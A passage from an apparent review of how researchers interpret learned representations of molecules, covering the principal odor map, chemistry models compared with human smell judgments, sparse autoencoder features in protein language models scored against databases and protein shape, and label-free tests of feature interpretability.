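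Impurities in the samples can lower a network's score even when it correctly predicts the smell of the molecule on the label. The researchers chemically analyzed 50 of the samples and found that in 15 of them the odor came from a contaminant. One sample smelled buttery because it contained traces of diacetyl, a butter flavoring. The researchers estimate that about 31% of all their samples had significant contamination.

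The team also tested the map on activity cliffs, where a small change in a molecule's structure greatly changes its smell. They assembled 41 triplets in which the molecule more similar in structure to a reference molecule smelled less like it. The network predicted this in 50% of the triplets and the random forest in 19%. The network's score shouldn't be read as guessing, because structural similarity gives the wrong answer in every triplet, but it still failed on about half of them.

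The map contains some information beyond descriptors. A simple linear model built on it predicted both how faint an odor people could detect and the similarity ratings that Snitz and colleagues had collected, and did better on each than a model based on standard chemical features. However, the map has no input for concentration and makes the same predictions for everyone. The atomic properties that Lee and colleagues list also leave out handedness, so the two mirror-image forms of carvone, which most people can tell apart, would occupy the same point.

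### Explaining the map by metabolism

Qian and colleagues tested the map on animals, for which odor descriptors mean nothing. They gathered 16 datasets from nine common model species, including mice, fruit flies and mosquitoes. The data ranged from single-receptor responses to whole-animal behavior, such as whether a mosquito avoids a chemical. For most datasets, they kept the map fixed and trained a random forest to predict the animal data from a molecule's position in the map. They compared it with a random forest that used general chemical features. For Pashkovski and colleagues' recordings from the mouse cortex, they compared distances between odors instead.

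The map matched or outperformed the general features on nearly all the datasets. It had no consistent advantage in predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as water solubility or drug side effects. It did worse than the general features at predicting which molecules bind to a group of receptors outside the nose, including ones for serotonin and dopamine, although a representation that captured chemistry better in general should have done better there too.

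Fragrance experts' vocabulary helps predict how insects respond to odors, which is surprising because insects and mammals evolved their odor receptors independently. Qian and colleagues suggest that the common factor is metabolism, the network of chemical reactions in living things. Most animals need to know whether fruit is ripe or meat is rotten, and the odors that signal this come from the same reactions everywhere.

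To test the idea, they used MetaCyc, a database of experimentally established metabolic reactions. They defined the metabolic distance between two molecules as the smallest number of reactions needed to turn one into the other. They sampled pairs of odorous molecules from the reaction networks of 17 species, taking 50 pairs at each distance from 1 to 12, and compared three ways of measuring how far apart the molecules in a pair are.

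| Measure of distance between two molecules | Correlation with metabolic distance |
|---|---|
| Principal odor map | 0.93 |
| Difference in counts of chemical fragments | 0.80 |
| Tanimoto distance (share of fragments not in common) | 0.71 |

The map leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained, compared with 36% for the better of the two structural measures. Much of the difference comes from single reactions that change a molecule's structure drastically but its smell only a little.

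Qian and colleagues then asked whether a series of reactions moves through the map in a steady direction. For a pathway that starts at A, passes through B and ends at D, they computed

smoothness at B = d(A, D) / (d(A, B) + d(B, D))

where d is the distance between two molecules. The result is 1 if B lies on the straight line from A to D. If A and D are 4 units apart and B is 2.5 units from each, it is 0.8. Pathways were smoother in the map than in the space of chemical fragments. This goes a little further than comparing distances, because a pathway that keeps to one direction gives that direction a meaning, such as "toward fermentation".

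The last test used 214 molecules found in 303 essential oils. Molecules from the same oil were closer together in the map than other pairs, and the effect was about twice as large as with structural measures. In one pair from rose oil and another from orange oil, the two molecules shared almost no structural fragments but were near each other in the map. All four molecules derive from the same precursor, geranyl diphosphate.

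### How far the metabolic evidence goes

This is the best case so far of explaining a learned representation by something other than descriptors. The biochemists worked out the reactions without considering how the molecules smelled. The explanation also leads Qian and colleagues to suggest that molecules that smell alike for no known reason may be neighbors in an undiscovered pathway, which a laboratory could check.

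The training labels may account for part of the result, though. If experts call two molecules "jasmine" partly because they know where both come from, a network trained on their labels will place the molecules together, and the map will appear to show independently that they occur together in nature. This problem is most serious for the essential oils. The experts' labeling cannot easily explain why the map predicts the responses of mosquito receptors.

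Structural similarity is another possible confound. A reaction usually preserves much of a molecule, so metabolic neighbors tend to have similar structures, and structure is the network's only input. The map did outperform both structural measures, but those are fixed formulas that had no training. A stricter comparison would use a network of the same design trained to predict something unrelated to smell. Sampling equal numbers of pairs at each distance from 1 to 12 probably also raised all three correlations, because real reaction networks contain far more short distances than long ones.

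The claim about evolution goes furthest beyond the data. Qian and colleagues propose testing it on animals with unusual diets, whose odor representations should differ from ours in predictable ways. They also cite some evidence from people, obtained without a neural network. More than 20 years ago, Chee-Ruiter found that smelling cis-jasmone, a component of jasmine, dulled people's perception of compounds that were metabolically related to it but not otherwise similar in structure.

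Even if metabolism does organize the map, most of the evidence concerns its overall layout. A correlation of 0.93 does not show what any one of the 256 dimensions encodes.

### Chemistry models that were never trained on smell

MoLFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to fill in hidden parts of written formulas of molecules, without any data about smell. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) still found that similarity between its representations correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.64 in Snitz and colleagues' data and 0.66 in Ravia and colleagues' data. An open-source copy of the principal odor map did about as well. MoLFormer's later layers matched people's judgments better than its early layers, which were better for recovering chemical properties.

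Odor labels were therefore unnecessary for matching these similarity ratings, but they helped more with predicting how people describe odors in words. The copy of the principal odor map predicted experts' labels better than MoLFormer did. It was also slightly better at predicting descriptor ratings, although neither model predicted those well.

*Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (Huang and Sun, July 2026) is a much less favorable audit of MoLFormer and a similar model, ChemBERTa. Huang and Sun first checked whether the human data were reliable enough to serve as a target. In two datasets, people had rated how intense, pleasant and familiar each molecule smelled. They randomly split the participants into halves, averaged the ratings within each half, and used RSA to compare the distances between molecules in one half with those in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times.

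| Comparison | RSA |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the participants, 476 molecules rated by 55 people | 0.743 (median) |
| Two halves of the participants, 73 molecules rated by 1,119 people | 0.855 (median) |
| One dataset with the other, on 63 shared molecules | 0.331 |
| Chemical representations with people | 0.019 to 0.158 |

The geometry of the human ratings was reproducible, so noisy ratings are unlikely to be the main reason for the models' low scores. MoLFormer and ChemBERTa did no better overall than conventional chemical features, and a standard fingerprint got the highest score, 0.158. Adding MoLFormer to conventional features did not clearly improve predictions of people's ratings either.

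On the molecules the two datasets share, a model that reproduced one dataset's geometry perfectly would score only 0.331 against the other, because that is how well the datasets agree. Different participants, procedures and rating scales may all contribute to the disagreement. A geometry can therefore be stable within one study and still not describe smell in general.

Huang and Sun point out that their audit does not test the principal odor map or any other model trained on smell. The audit's target also leaves out most of what distinguishes one smell from another. If people found lemon and rose equally intense, pleasant and familiar, the target distance between them would be zero. Intensity depends on concentration, which is not part of a molecule's formula, and familiarity depends on what a person has smelled before.

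This probably explains much of the conflict with Taleb and colleagues, who used people's judgments of overall similarity. Many of those judgments also involved mixtures, some of which shared ingredients, and mixtures that share ingredients look similar in almost any representation. An audit of smell-specific models could keep Huang and Sun's procedure but should use direct similarity judgments as its target.

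### Six odor spaces that predict one another

If models with different designs arrange odors in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared six odor spaces. Two came from DeepNose and the open-source copy of the principal odor map, which are networks that predict descriptors from molecules. Two came from language models that convert written descriptions of odors into lists of numbers. The last two came from the descriptors in GoodScents and Leffingwell, without a neural network.

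In *DeepNose*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a receptor has no access to a list of bonds and encounters a molecule's shape from any angle. Instead of a graph, they therefore gave their network three-dimensional images of each molecule in 640 orientations and averaged the results into 96 features. The network can distinguish mirror-image molecules.

For each pair of spaces, Mascart and colleagues fitted a linear mapping on 80% of the shared molecules and used it to predict the positions of the rest. When they used DeepNose to predict positions in the copy of the principal odor map, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true positions. When they used the spaces based on written descriptions to predict those based on descriptors, the correlations were 0.62 to 0.72.

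They also estimated how many dimensions the spaces share, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each space, that correlate as strongly as possible. The estimate is the sum of the squared correlations, so three pairs with correlations of 1, 0.5 and 0 would count as 1.25 shared dimensions. DeepNose and the copy of the principal odor map shared about 21. That number measures the overlap between two models, and smell itself may have more dimensions or fewer.

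The six spaces are much less independent than their designs suggest. Both molecular networks learned from GoodScents and Leffingwell, and the written descriptions came from those two databases and a third. If experts habitually call two different smells "woody", all six spaces will tend to place them close together. The agreement shows that very different methods can extract the same structure from largely the same words. Shared training data creates a similar problem for judging whether general AI models converge.

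Data from mice provide a more independent check. Mascart and colleagues used recordings of the olfactory bulb's responses to 59 odors to fit a linear mapping from neural activity to a language model's representation of sentences. They left out one odor at a time and generated an English description of it from the mouse's response. They scored the descriptions with ODIEU, their benchmark of human descriptions of more than 10,000 molecules, which compares how closely a machine's description resembles a person's with how closely two people's descriptions resemble each other. The mouse-based descriptions scored 0.43, compared with 0.25 for chance and 0.58 for agreement between people. With a second language model as the judge, the three figures were 0.36, 0.14 and 0.55.

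The mouse recordings contain no words, so some of the structure in human descriptions must correspond to something in the mouse's response. But the mapping required descriptions of the other 58 odors to produce one for the 59th, so it would produce an English description even for an odor that English describes badly.

Mascart and colleagues also found that two free descriptions of the same molecule resembled each other more than they resembled sentences a language model wrote from a list of descriptors. They conclude that the syntax of a description carries information that the list loses. The difference could also come from the style of the machine-written sentences, or from details that the people who compiled the lists left out.

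### Learning smells from pictures

Images can replace words in training. For *New York Smells* (2025), Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues carried a camera and an electronic nose around the city's parks, streets, libraries and dining halls. The electronic nose has 32 polymer sensors whose electrical resistance changes as they absorb odor molecules. The team recorded the background air for ten seconds, then took two ten-second samples of an object's smell. The dataset has 7,000 smell-image pairs from 3,500 objects.

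They trained one network on smells and another on images so that a smell and its own image would have similar representations. The loss for one smell is

loss = −log( exp(s · v / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s · vⱼ / τ) )

where s represents the smell, v its own image, and vⱼ each image in turn, including the right one. The constant τ is 0.07. Suppose there is only one rival image and the right image is ahead by 0.1 in similarity. The fraction is then 0.81, and training increases it by widening the gap. A matching loss runs from images to smells.

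In tests, the network ranked 933 images by how well they matched a smell. The correct image had a median rank of 28, compared with 467 for guessing and 329 for a network that used the "smellprint", a conventional summary of the sensor readings. However, the training and test data came from the same recording sessions. The team held 60 sessions, so if the test images were spread evenly, each session would have about 16. A network could reach a median rank of about 8 by identifying the session, perhaps from the background air, without any information about the object.

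A test with two species of grass avoids most of this problem. Ozguroglu and colleagues sampled the grasses alternately on the same lawn and held out one whole session for testing. A simple classifier based on the learned representation correctly identified 92.9% of 42 samples. The same approach with smellprints reached 90.0%, a difference of about one sample. The test shows that the device can distinguish the grasses, but it provides little evidence that the raw signal is better.

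To find out what the network had learned, the researchers tested whether it could recognize objects and materials, using labels that the AI model GPT-4o had assigned from the images. The best networks trained with images identified 19.8% of objects and 14.0% of materials, compared with about 2% for guessing. The representations reflect the chemistry of the electronic nose's 32 polymers, and Ozguroglu and colleagues caution that representations do not easily transfer even from one electronic nose to another.

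### What structure leaves out

Models that predict smell from molecular structure mostly leave out the biology of the nose. Barwich, who also disputes that fixed neural maps exist, argues that this is a mistake. A correlation between chemical features and odor descriptors does not show which features cause a smell. That depends on what the receptors respond to, and receptors may group molecules differently than chemists do.

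Experiments on mouse receptor neurons support this argument. Researchers grouped several ketones, a class of small odorous molecules, by how many neurons they activated in common. These groups differed from the conventional chemical ones. One important property was the size of a molecule's polar surface, which plays little role in the usual classifications. Mice that had become used to one ketone also lost interest in others that activated the same neurons, so grouping ketones by shared neurons predicted behavior better than grouping them by conventional chemistry.

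Barwich mainly criticized earlier models, which relied on ready-made lists of chemical features, whereas a graph network learns its own. Qian and colleagues found that the principal odor map predicted receptor responses better than general chemical features did, which suggests that training on odor descriptors had captured at least some of what receptors detect. This weakens the charge that structure-based models find the wrong features, but it does not refute the point about causes, because a network can predict a receptor's response from anything that correlates with the real trigger.

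The missing biology should matter most for mixtures, because a model that averages the positions of the ingredients cannot represent one odorant blocking another's receptor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their map gives no clear guidance about mixtures. Differences between people pose a similar problem. Androstenone smells of urine to some people and of wood to others, partly because of variations in a receptor gene, but its structure, and therefore its place on the map, is the same for everyone.

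## Protein models: matching features to databases, sequence and structure

The principal odor map was trained on experts' descriptions of smells, but a protein language model learns from protein sequences alone. Researchers use human labels only afterwards, when they try to interpret the model's features. They can compare the features with large databases of known protein functions. Many proteins also have a known three-dimensional structure, so researchers can describe a feature by the shape of the corresponding part of the molecule, even if nobody has recorded what that part does.

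### Learning from hidden residues

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each position in the chain is a residue, and biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, so insulin's sequence begins MALWMRLLPLLA. ESM-2, the model in most of the studies below, learned by filling in gaps. During training, its developers hid about 15% of the residues in each sequence, and the network predicted them from the rest. The loss for a hidden residue is

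loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct amino acid)

Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids costs 3.0, while giving the correct one a probability of 50% costs 0.7.

A network can lower this loss by learning which residues depend on one another. Two residues far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds, and a mutation in one then often goes with a mutation in the other. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, trace ESM-2's ability to predict structure to such statistics. The review *From conservation scores to language models* cites work in which up to 63% of a protein language model's strongest attention links joined residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. It adds that this correlation does not prove the model relies on structure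 to make its predictions.

The features are hard to interpret by eye because the inputs that activate them most are strings of letters like insulin's, not readable text. Nobody can tell by looking that two dissimilar strings fold into the same shape. Specialists can work out what each feature represents one at a time, but *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* notes that this work still relies heavily on manual analysis.

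### Scoring features against a database

The usual shortcut is to look for a match in a database. Swiss-Prot holds protein entries that curators have reviewed, many of which mark the residues that bind a metal or carry out a reaction. InterPro combines several databases of protein families, functional sites and domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). Researchers train an SAE on the model's activity at each residue, record where each feature is active, and score the overlap with each label:

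F1 = 2 × overlap / (active residues + labeled residues)

Suppose a feature is active on 80 residues, a database marks 100 residues as belonging to zinc fingers (small folds that hold a zinc atom), and 60 residues are in both groups. F1 is then (2 × 60)/(80 + 100), or about 0.67, on a scale where a perfect match is 1.

*InterPLM* (2024) applied this approach to every layer of ESM-2. It found features for many things, including zinc fingers, enzyme active sites, disulfide bonds and the signals that send a protein to the mitochondria, and used the language model Claude to write descriptions of features. Researchers can also use such matches as targets when they alter a feature, as *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did to generate sequences with zinc fingers.

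*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, a 2025 paper by Gujral and colleagues, also examined representations of whole proteins. Many of the features in these representations were closely associated with terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of protein functions that runs from general to specific. Claude wrote descriptions of features in this study too. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of a unit that detects proteins that carry ions or amino acids across a cell's outer membrane. The most common features represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

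A feature can have a low F1 because the database is incomplete. Suppose 15 of the 20 residues where the feature seemed wrong really are in zinc fingers that curators have not recorded. The true F1 is then 150/195, or 0.77. Databases have many such gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading catalog of short functional motifs contained only about 350 of them in 2025.

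A feature also scores lower if it is more specific than the label. A feature that marks exactly one quarter of a domain, in every protein that has that domain, has no false positives but gets an F1 of only 0.4.

Researchers have responded to these problems in two ways. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) searched more than 20 annotation sources and checked whether the regions that activate a feature have similar structures. Liu, Lei and colleagues instead built biological meaning into the SAE's training, because ordinary SAE features often mix several concepts. This should make features easier to label, but it gives up some of the SAE's main advantage, the ability to find patterns nobody has defined.

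### How many features get a label

The share of features that researchers can label depends heavily on what they count as a label. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a strict rule. They taught a general chat model to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about protein function. The model gets its input from ESM-C, a newer relative of ESM-2, rather than from the letters of a sequence. While predicting a structure, it builds an internal record of each residue, which it consults when it answers questions. Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on this record, and another on the ESM-C input for comparison.

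They tested the features against 562 labels for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. That makes about 152 million feature-label pairs, so some will match by luck. A random direction can also track real biology, because the model's activity is already organized by biology. To allow for both, they gave a feature a label only if it predicted that label on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7% of the trained features and 1.1% of the untrained ones got a label, which suggests that about one label in twelve could be spurious.

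Most of the labeled features detect a protein family or domain. About one in a hundred detects a particular kind of residue. One of these detects the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96), and another detects the cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 of 0.75).

| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Active-site labels with their own feature (of 69) | Binding-site labels with their own feature (of 141) |
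|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 7 | 17 |
| Folding record, before training on function | 13.6% | 13 | 32 |
| Folding record, after training on function | 13.7% | 19 | 35 |

The ESM-C input ranks first by number of labeled features but last by number of functional sites they cover, because so many of its features detect families. Ranking two representations by a single coverage figure can therefore put them in the wrong order for someone who wants to find active sites.

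The unlabeled features may still matter. When Lu and colleagues replaced the folding record with the SAE's copy of it, the model's accuracy on questions about function fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774. The copy uses all the features, so the test does not show how much the unlabeled ones contribute.

### Descriptions for all 16,384 features

At the other extreme, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that several GPT-5 agents wrote a detailed description of each of the 16,384 features in another ESM-C dictionary. The reported categories include structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites (2,984) and catalytic functions (1,189).

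The dictionary comes from a 2026 preprint by Candido and colleagues, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released the model and a map of 6.8 billion proteins based on it. Hu and colleagues date the release to January 2026, but Axios reported it on May 27 in *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). An automated pipeline summarizes each feature by relating it to known biology in protein databases, according to Biohub's code repository, *A world model of protein biology*.

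The figure of 16,384 is therefore just the size of the dictionary. A pipeline that writes a summary for every feature reaches 100% coverage whether or not the summaries are accurate. Because it draws on existing databases, it is also likely to describe an unknown pattern as the nearest known one, which is the "bad lot" problem that Räz raised.

The gap between 100% and 21.3% comes mostly from the rule, since both dictionaries describe ESM-C, have 16,384 features and allow 64 to be active at each residue. The choice of layer may also contribute. Lu and colleagues used the final layer, which carried less information about function than earlier layers in their tests, while Biohub used layer 60, about three quarters of the way through. Dictionary size matters too. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one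 has separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

The features can be useful without their descriptions. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign 974 microbial enzymes to 161 classes, using only which features were most active in each protein. The classifier was correct 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a standard search for similar sequences and 57.3% for a classifier that used three-letter fragments. Adding how strongly each feature was active raised accuracy to 85.6%. The benchmark did not include a classifier based on ESM-C's raw activity, so these results do not show that the SAE itself helped.

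Hu and colleagues used the descriptions afterwards to explain the results. The description of the most informative single feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, fittingly mentions their typical catalytic residues. But the feature is a poor predictor on its own, with a mutual information with enzyme class of 0.025, less than 5% of what it would take to separate hydrolases from other enzymes.

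### When the database is incomplete

Some features may point to gaps in a database that experiments could fill. The nanobody study found SAE features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features were active at residues already known to stabilize the protein, and others at residues nobody had characterized, which are candidates for laboratory testing.

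Lu and colleagues describe a case where the experiment has already been done, using the model's attention instead of an SAE feature. Biologists did not know what the human protein TMEM68 does until 2023, when they showed that it makes a type of fat and stops working if a particular histidine is changed. RumiFold's training on functions and functional residues left out TMEM68 and its close relatives. When prompted for the protein's function, the model placed 11% of its attention on that histidine, about five times as much as on any of the other 323 residues. A later training set contained the cow version, but only with general labels about membranes.

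This is a selected example, and Lu and colleagues do not present it as a discovery, because comparing the enzyme with related ones would have pointed to the same histidine. Across 369 other enzymes, the model's attention identified known active sites no better than a measure of how deeply each residue is buried in the protein.

The open cases are closer to predictions. The model's written answer described the mouse protein DORIP1 as cutting other proteins, and that answer depended mostly on one cysteine. A separate classifier built on the same model gave this function a low score, and nobody has tested the prediction.

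### Predicting a feature from the protein's shape

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to interpret features without the database. They asked whether the local shape of a protein predicts which of its residues activate a feature. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on layers 2, 4 and 6 of the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and represents each residue by 320 numbers.

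The shapes came from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. Setlur and colleagues reduced each structure to its backbone, with one point cᵢ for the central carbon atom of each residue. From these points they computed the direction of the chain and its curvature:

Tᵢ = (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁) / ‖cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁‖

κᵢ = ‖Tᵢ₋₁ × Tᵢ‖

The curvature κ is the sine of the angle between one direction and the next. It is 0 where the chain runs straight and 0.5 where it turns by 30°. Other measurements describe how the chain twists, how flat it is, and how many residues from elsewhere in the chain lie within 8 or 12 ångströms. Together with the proportions of five groups of amino acids, such as water-repelling ones, these measurements gave 44 numbers for the 21-residue stretch around each position.

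For each feature, they trained a classifier of 80 small decision trees on up to 500 of the proteins that activated the feature most. They counted a residue as active if the feature's activation there was in the top fifth of its nonzero values. The classifier had to distinguish these residues from inactive ones and from weakly active ones, which are harder to exclude.

Setlur and colleagues shuffled the positions of the active residues within each protein 100 times to see what scores chance would produce. This kept the number of active residues the same but broke any link with shape. They called a feature annotated if its real score was significantly better than the shuffled scores, after a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the annotated features. They ran the same kind of test on four other ways of explaining a feature.

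| Explanation | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Short sequence motif | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Position in the chain | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| InterPro label for the residues | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| InterPro label for the whole protein | 56.1% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Any of these | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

A classifier trained on the real pattern might score better on it than on shuffled patterns just because it has memorized the real one. The researchers checked this for layer 4 by retraining the classifiers on every shuffled pattern, and the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. Using one model's predicted structures to explain another model also risks circularity, but for seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, the scores were within about 0.03 of those based on AlphaFold's structures.

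### Why significance is not predictive strength

By the same test, position in the chain annotates 79% of the features in layer 4. The position rules are as simple as "within the first 20 residues", and few people would say they explain four fifths of what a layer represents. They pass because the test only requires an explanation to do better than chance.

With enough data, even a poor explanation can predict where a feature activates significantly better than chance. For example, a feature might activate on 1,500 of 150,000 residues, and a classifier might pick out 3,000 residues, of which 90 are active. Chance would give about 30, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the result is highly significant. But 97% of the residues the classifier picked are inactive, and it missed 1,410 of the 1,500 active ones.

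Setlur and colleagues therefore also report predictive strength, measured as the area under the precision–recall curve. The classifier ranks residues from most to least likely to be active. Precision is the share of its picks that are active, recall is the share of active residues it finds, and the area is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. On 10,000 new proteins, 82% of the layer 4 features with significant shape annotations scored below 0.3, and only 6% above 0.6. In layers 2 and 6, more than 90% scored below 0.3.

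These results and the earlier ones show how much the rule determines the coverage:

| Study | What counts as explaining a feature | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub, ESM-C | Agents wrote a description | 100% |
| Setlur and colleagues, layer 4 | Shape predicts it better than chance | 93% |
| Setlur and colleagues, layer 4 | Shape predicts it with a score above 0.3 | About 17% |
| Lu and colleagues, folding record | It predicts a label better than an untrained dictionary does | 13.7% |
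| Setlur and colleagues, layer 4 | Shape predicts it with a score above 0.6 | About 6% |

The rows use different models and dictionaries, so they do not rank the methods. The two middle rows have similar values, but one measures shape and the other biological labels.

Shape has higher coverage than InterPro, but this does not mean that shape explains more. For each feature, the shape method trains a new classifier on 44 measurements, while the InterPro method can only choose the single best entry. The test is also harder for the whole-protein version, because even shuffled labels typically get an F1 of about 0.5.

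Another limitation of the shape test is that it uses only proteins that already activate the feature strongly, and checks which of their residues are active. A feature might be active at tight turns in one family of enzymes but inactive at equally tight turns in every other protein. The classifier would still score well, but "tight turn" would be a poor description of the feature.

### Several features under one label

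Shape is more clearly useful for separating features that share a database label. In layer 4, four features matched the InterPro entry for the "histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On one protein, two were active in different sections of the helices at one end of the domain, another in the links between two groups of helices, and the last in the helices that follow. Across the proteins they shared, the features usually had no active residues in common. Shape predicted all four well, with scores above 0.65.

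To look for such cases systematically, Setlur and colleagues compared how much each feature's classifier relied on each of the 44 measurements. They called two features distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their lists of reliance scores was below 0.5. For example, the lists (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have a similarity of 0.2. By this measure, shape distinguished 59% of the cases with a shared label in layer 2, 78% in layer 4 and 69% in layer 6.

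The measure is indirect because it compares which measurements matter, not what values they take. A feature for sharp bends and a feature for straight stretches could look identical because both rely on curvature. Conversely, if two measurements carry the same information, which one a classifier relies on may be arbitrary, and this can make similar features look different. Comparing where the features are active, as in the four-feature example, avoids both problems.

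### Proteins that nobody has annotated

Many known protein sequences come from DNA found in soil, seawater and other environments, often from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Most database labels don't help with these proteins, so it makes sense to use their shape. Setlur and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on Swiss-Prot to 50,000 families of these proteins, without retraining the classifiers.

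In layer 6, 91% of the features were active on at least some of these proteins. But shape predicted where a feature was active for only 420 features, or 4% of the dictionary, if the typical score had to be above 0.5. At least one feature reached that score in 16% of the families, which together contain about 1.6 million sequences. One feature, active where two strands of a twisted sheet meet at a turn, scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six unannotated families.

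So some features still correspond to shape in unfamiliar proteins. They can show a biologist that part of such a protein resembles a known structural pattern, which may suggest other proteins to compare it with but does not reveal its function. AlphaFold's confidence scores are also lower for these proteins, so their predicted shapes are less reliable.

### Removing features linked to shape

All this evidence is correlational. To test whether ESM-2 uses the features, Setlur and colleagues weakened some of them in layer 4 and observed how the model's predicted contacts changed. A contact is a pair of residues close together in the folded protein. They looked most closely at feature 373, whose best predictor was the distance along the chain between residues in contact. They reduced it in 11 steps, from full strength to zero, in the 20 proteins that activated it most. The measure of contact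 distance changed steadily with each step, as one would expect if the feature contributes to the prediction.

They then removed each of 200 features across 947 proteins. For many features, removal changed the associated shape measurement more than removing control features that were active about as often.

These results support a causal role for the features in the model's predictions, but the details are uncertain. According to the main text, removing feature 373 makes contacts at medium distances along the chain less likely, but according to a figure caption, it makes them more likely. The small version of ESM-2 does not produce a full structure, so the experiment could not show whether the predicted fold would change. Setlur and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

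### Whether geometry replaces human concepts

Matching features to a protein's shape does not depend on a catalog of known functions or on what curators found interesting. Anyone can compute the curvature of a protein that no biologist has studied. But people chose the 44 measurements, and a feature that tracks a property not among them will look unexplained, like a smell whose descriptor is missing from the list. The measurements are also human concepts, though more basic and more widely applicable than "kinase".

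They also leave out a lot of biology. The backbone has one point per residue, so it omits the side chains that carry out most chemical reactions. Replacing a key residue can stop an enzyme from working while barely moving the backbone. Residues that work together can also be far apart along the chain. The three catalytic residues of subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts proteins, are numbers 137, 168 and 325, too spread out for a window of 21 residues. The classifier can count how many residues from distant parts of the chain are nearby in space, but it can't identify them.

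A classifier with 80 decision trees is also a poor description of a feature. It can predict where the feature is active, and a person can inspect which measurements matter most, but someone still has to look at the structures to come up with a phrase like "a turn between two strands". There may be no such phrase for the many features that shape predicts only weakly. These features could represent chemistry, evolutionary history or a combination that no one has measured, or they could be artifacts of the SAE.

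### Molecules written as text

Chemical language models are a useful comparison because chemists have names for most small molecular fragments. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, trained SAEs on MoLFormer, the model that earlier matched people's judgments of smell, which reads molecules as strings (ethanol is CCO). They matched features to a library of chemical patterns, requiring an F1 of at least 0.5. Some features represented fragments smaller than the groups chemists usually name. The model seemed to represent carboxylic acids and amides by combining features for pairs of atoms that the two groups share, instead of having a separate feature for each group.

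Other features describe the text rather than the molecule. Some track a symbol's position in the string, and others are active on everything except, for example, carbon atoms. Chemists can separate the two kinds of feature without naming them, because the same molecule can be written in several ways. Ethanol can also be written as OCC, and a feature that changes when only the spelling changes must depend partly on the notation. Kenneth and colleagues found that respelling a molecule disturbed MoLFormer's representations more than introducing errors that made the string invalid. Protein sequences have a fixed direction and one standard spelling, so this test has no direct equivalent for ESM-2.

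Even with chemists' vocabulary, some features had no clear interpretation. One was active on an oxygen atom between two rings and distinguished two structurally similar molecules that differ in how they affect CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. A single pair is weak evidence, but a researcher could test the feature on hundreds of other pairs without having a name for it.

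## Tests of a feature that need no name for it

The protein studies mostly judged a feature by how well it matched a database entry, a description or a measurement of shape. A feature that matches none of these may still respond to something consistent, and researchers can look for that consistency before anyone names it.

### Two questions in one score

The usual score for an SAE feature measures how well a written description predicts where the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the feature from the quality of the description. Suppose a feature is active on the last item of every list. If a language model describes it as "nouns near punctuation", the description will be bad at predicting where the feature is active, and a coherent feature will get a poor score.

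Paulo and Belrose also question whether a feature's meaning must fit into a short phrase for the feature to be interpretable. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't. Smell researchers rely on the same ability when they ask people to compare odors that nobody in the study can name.

### The intruder test

In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a judge reads five short passages. Four of them activate the feature at about the same strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. Highlighting shows which words activate the feature, and the intruder has random words highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and the feature's score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets, compared with 20% for guessing.

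The intruder test resembles the triangle test with three jars in format, but it tests whether four different passages have something in common rather than whether two smells differ.

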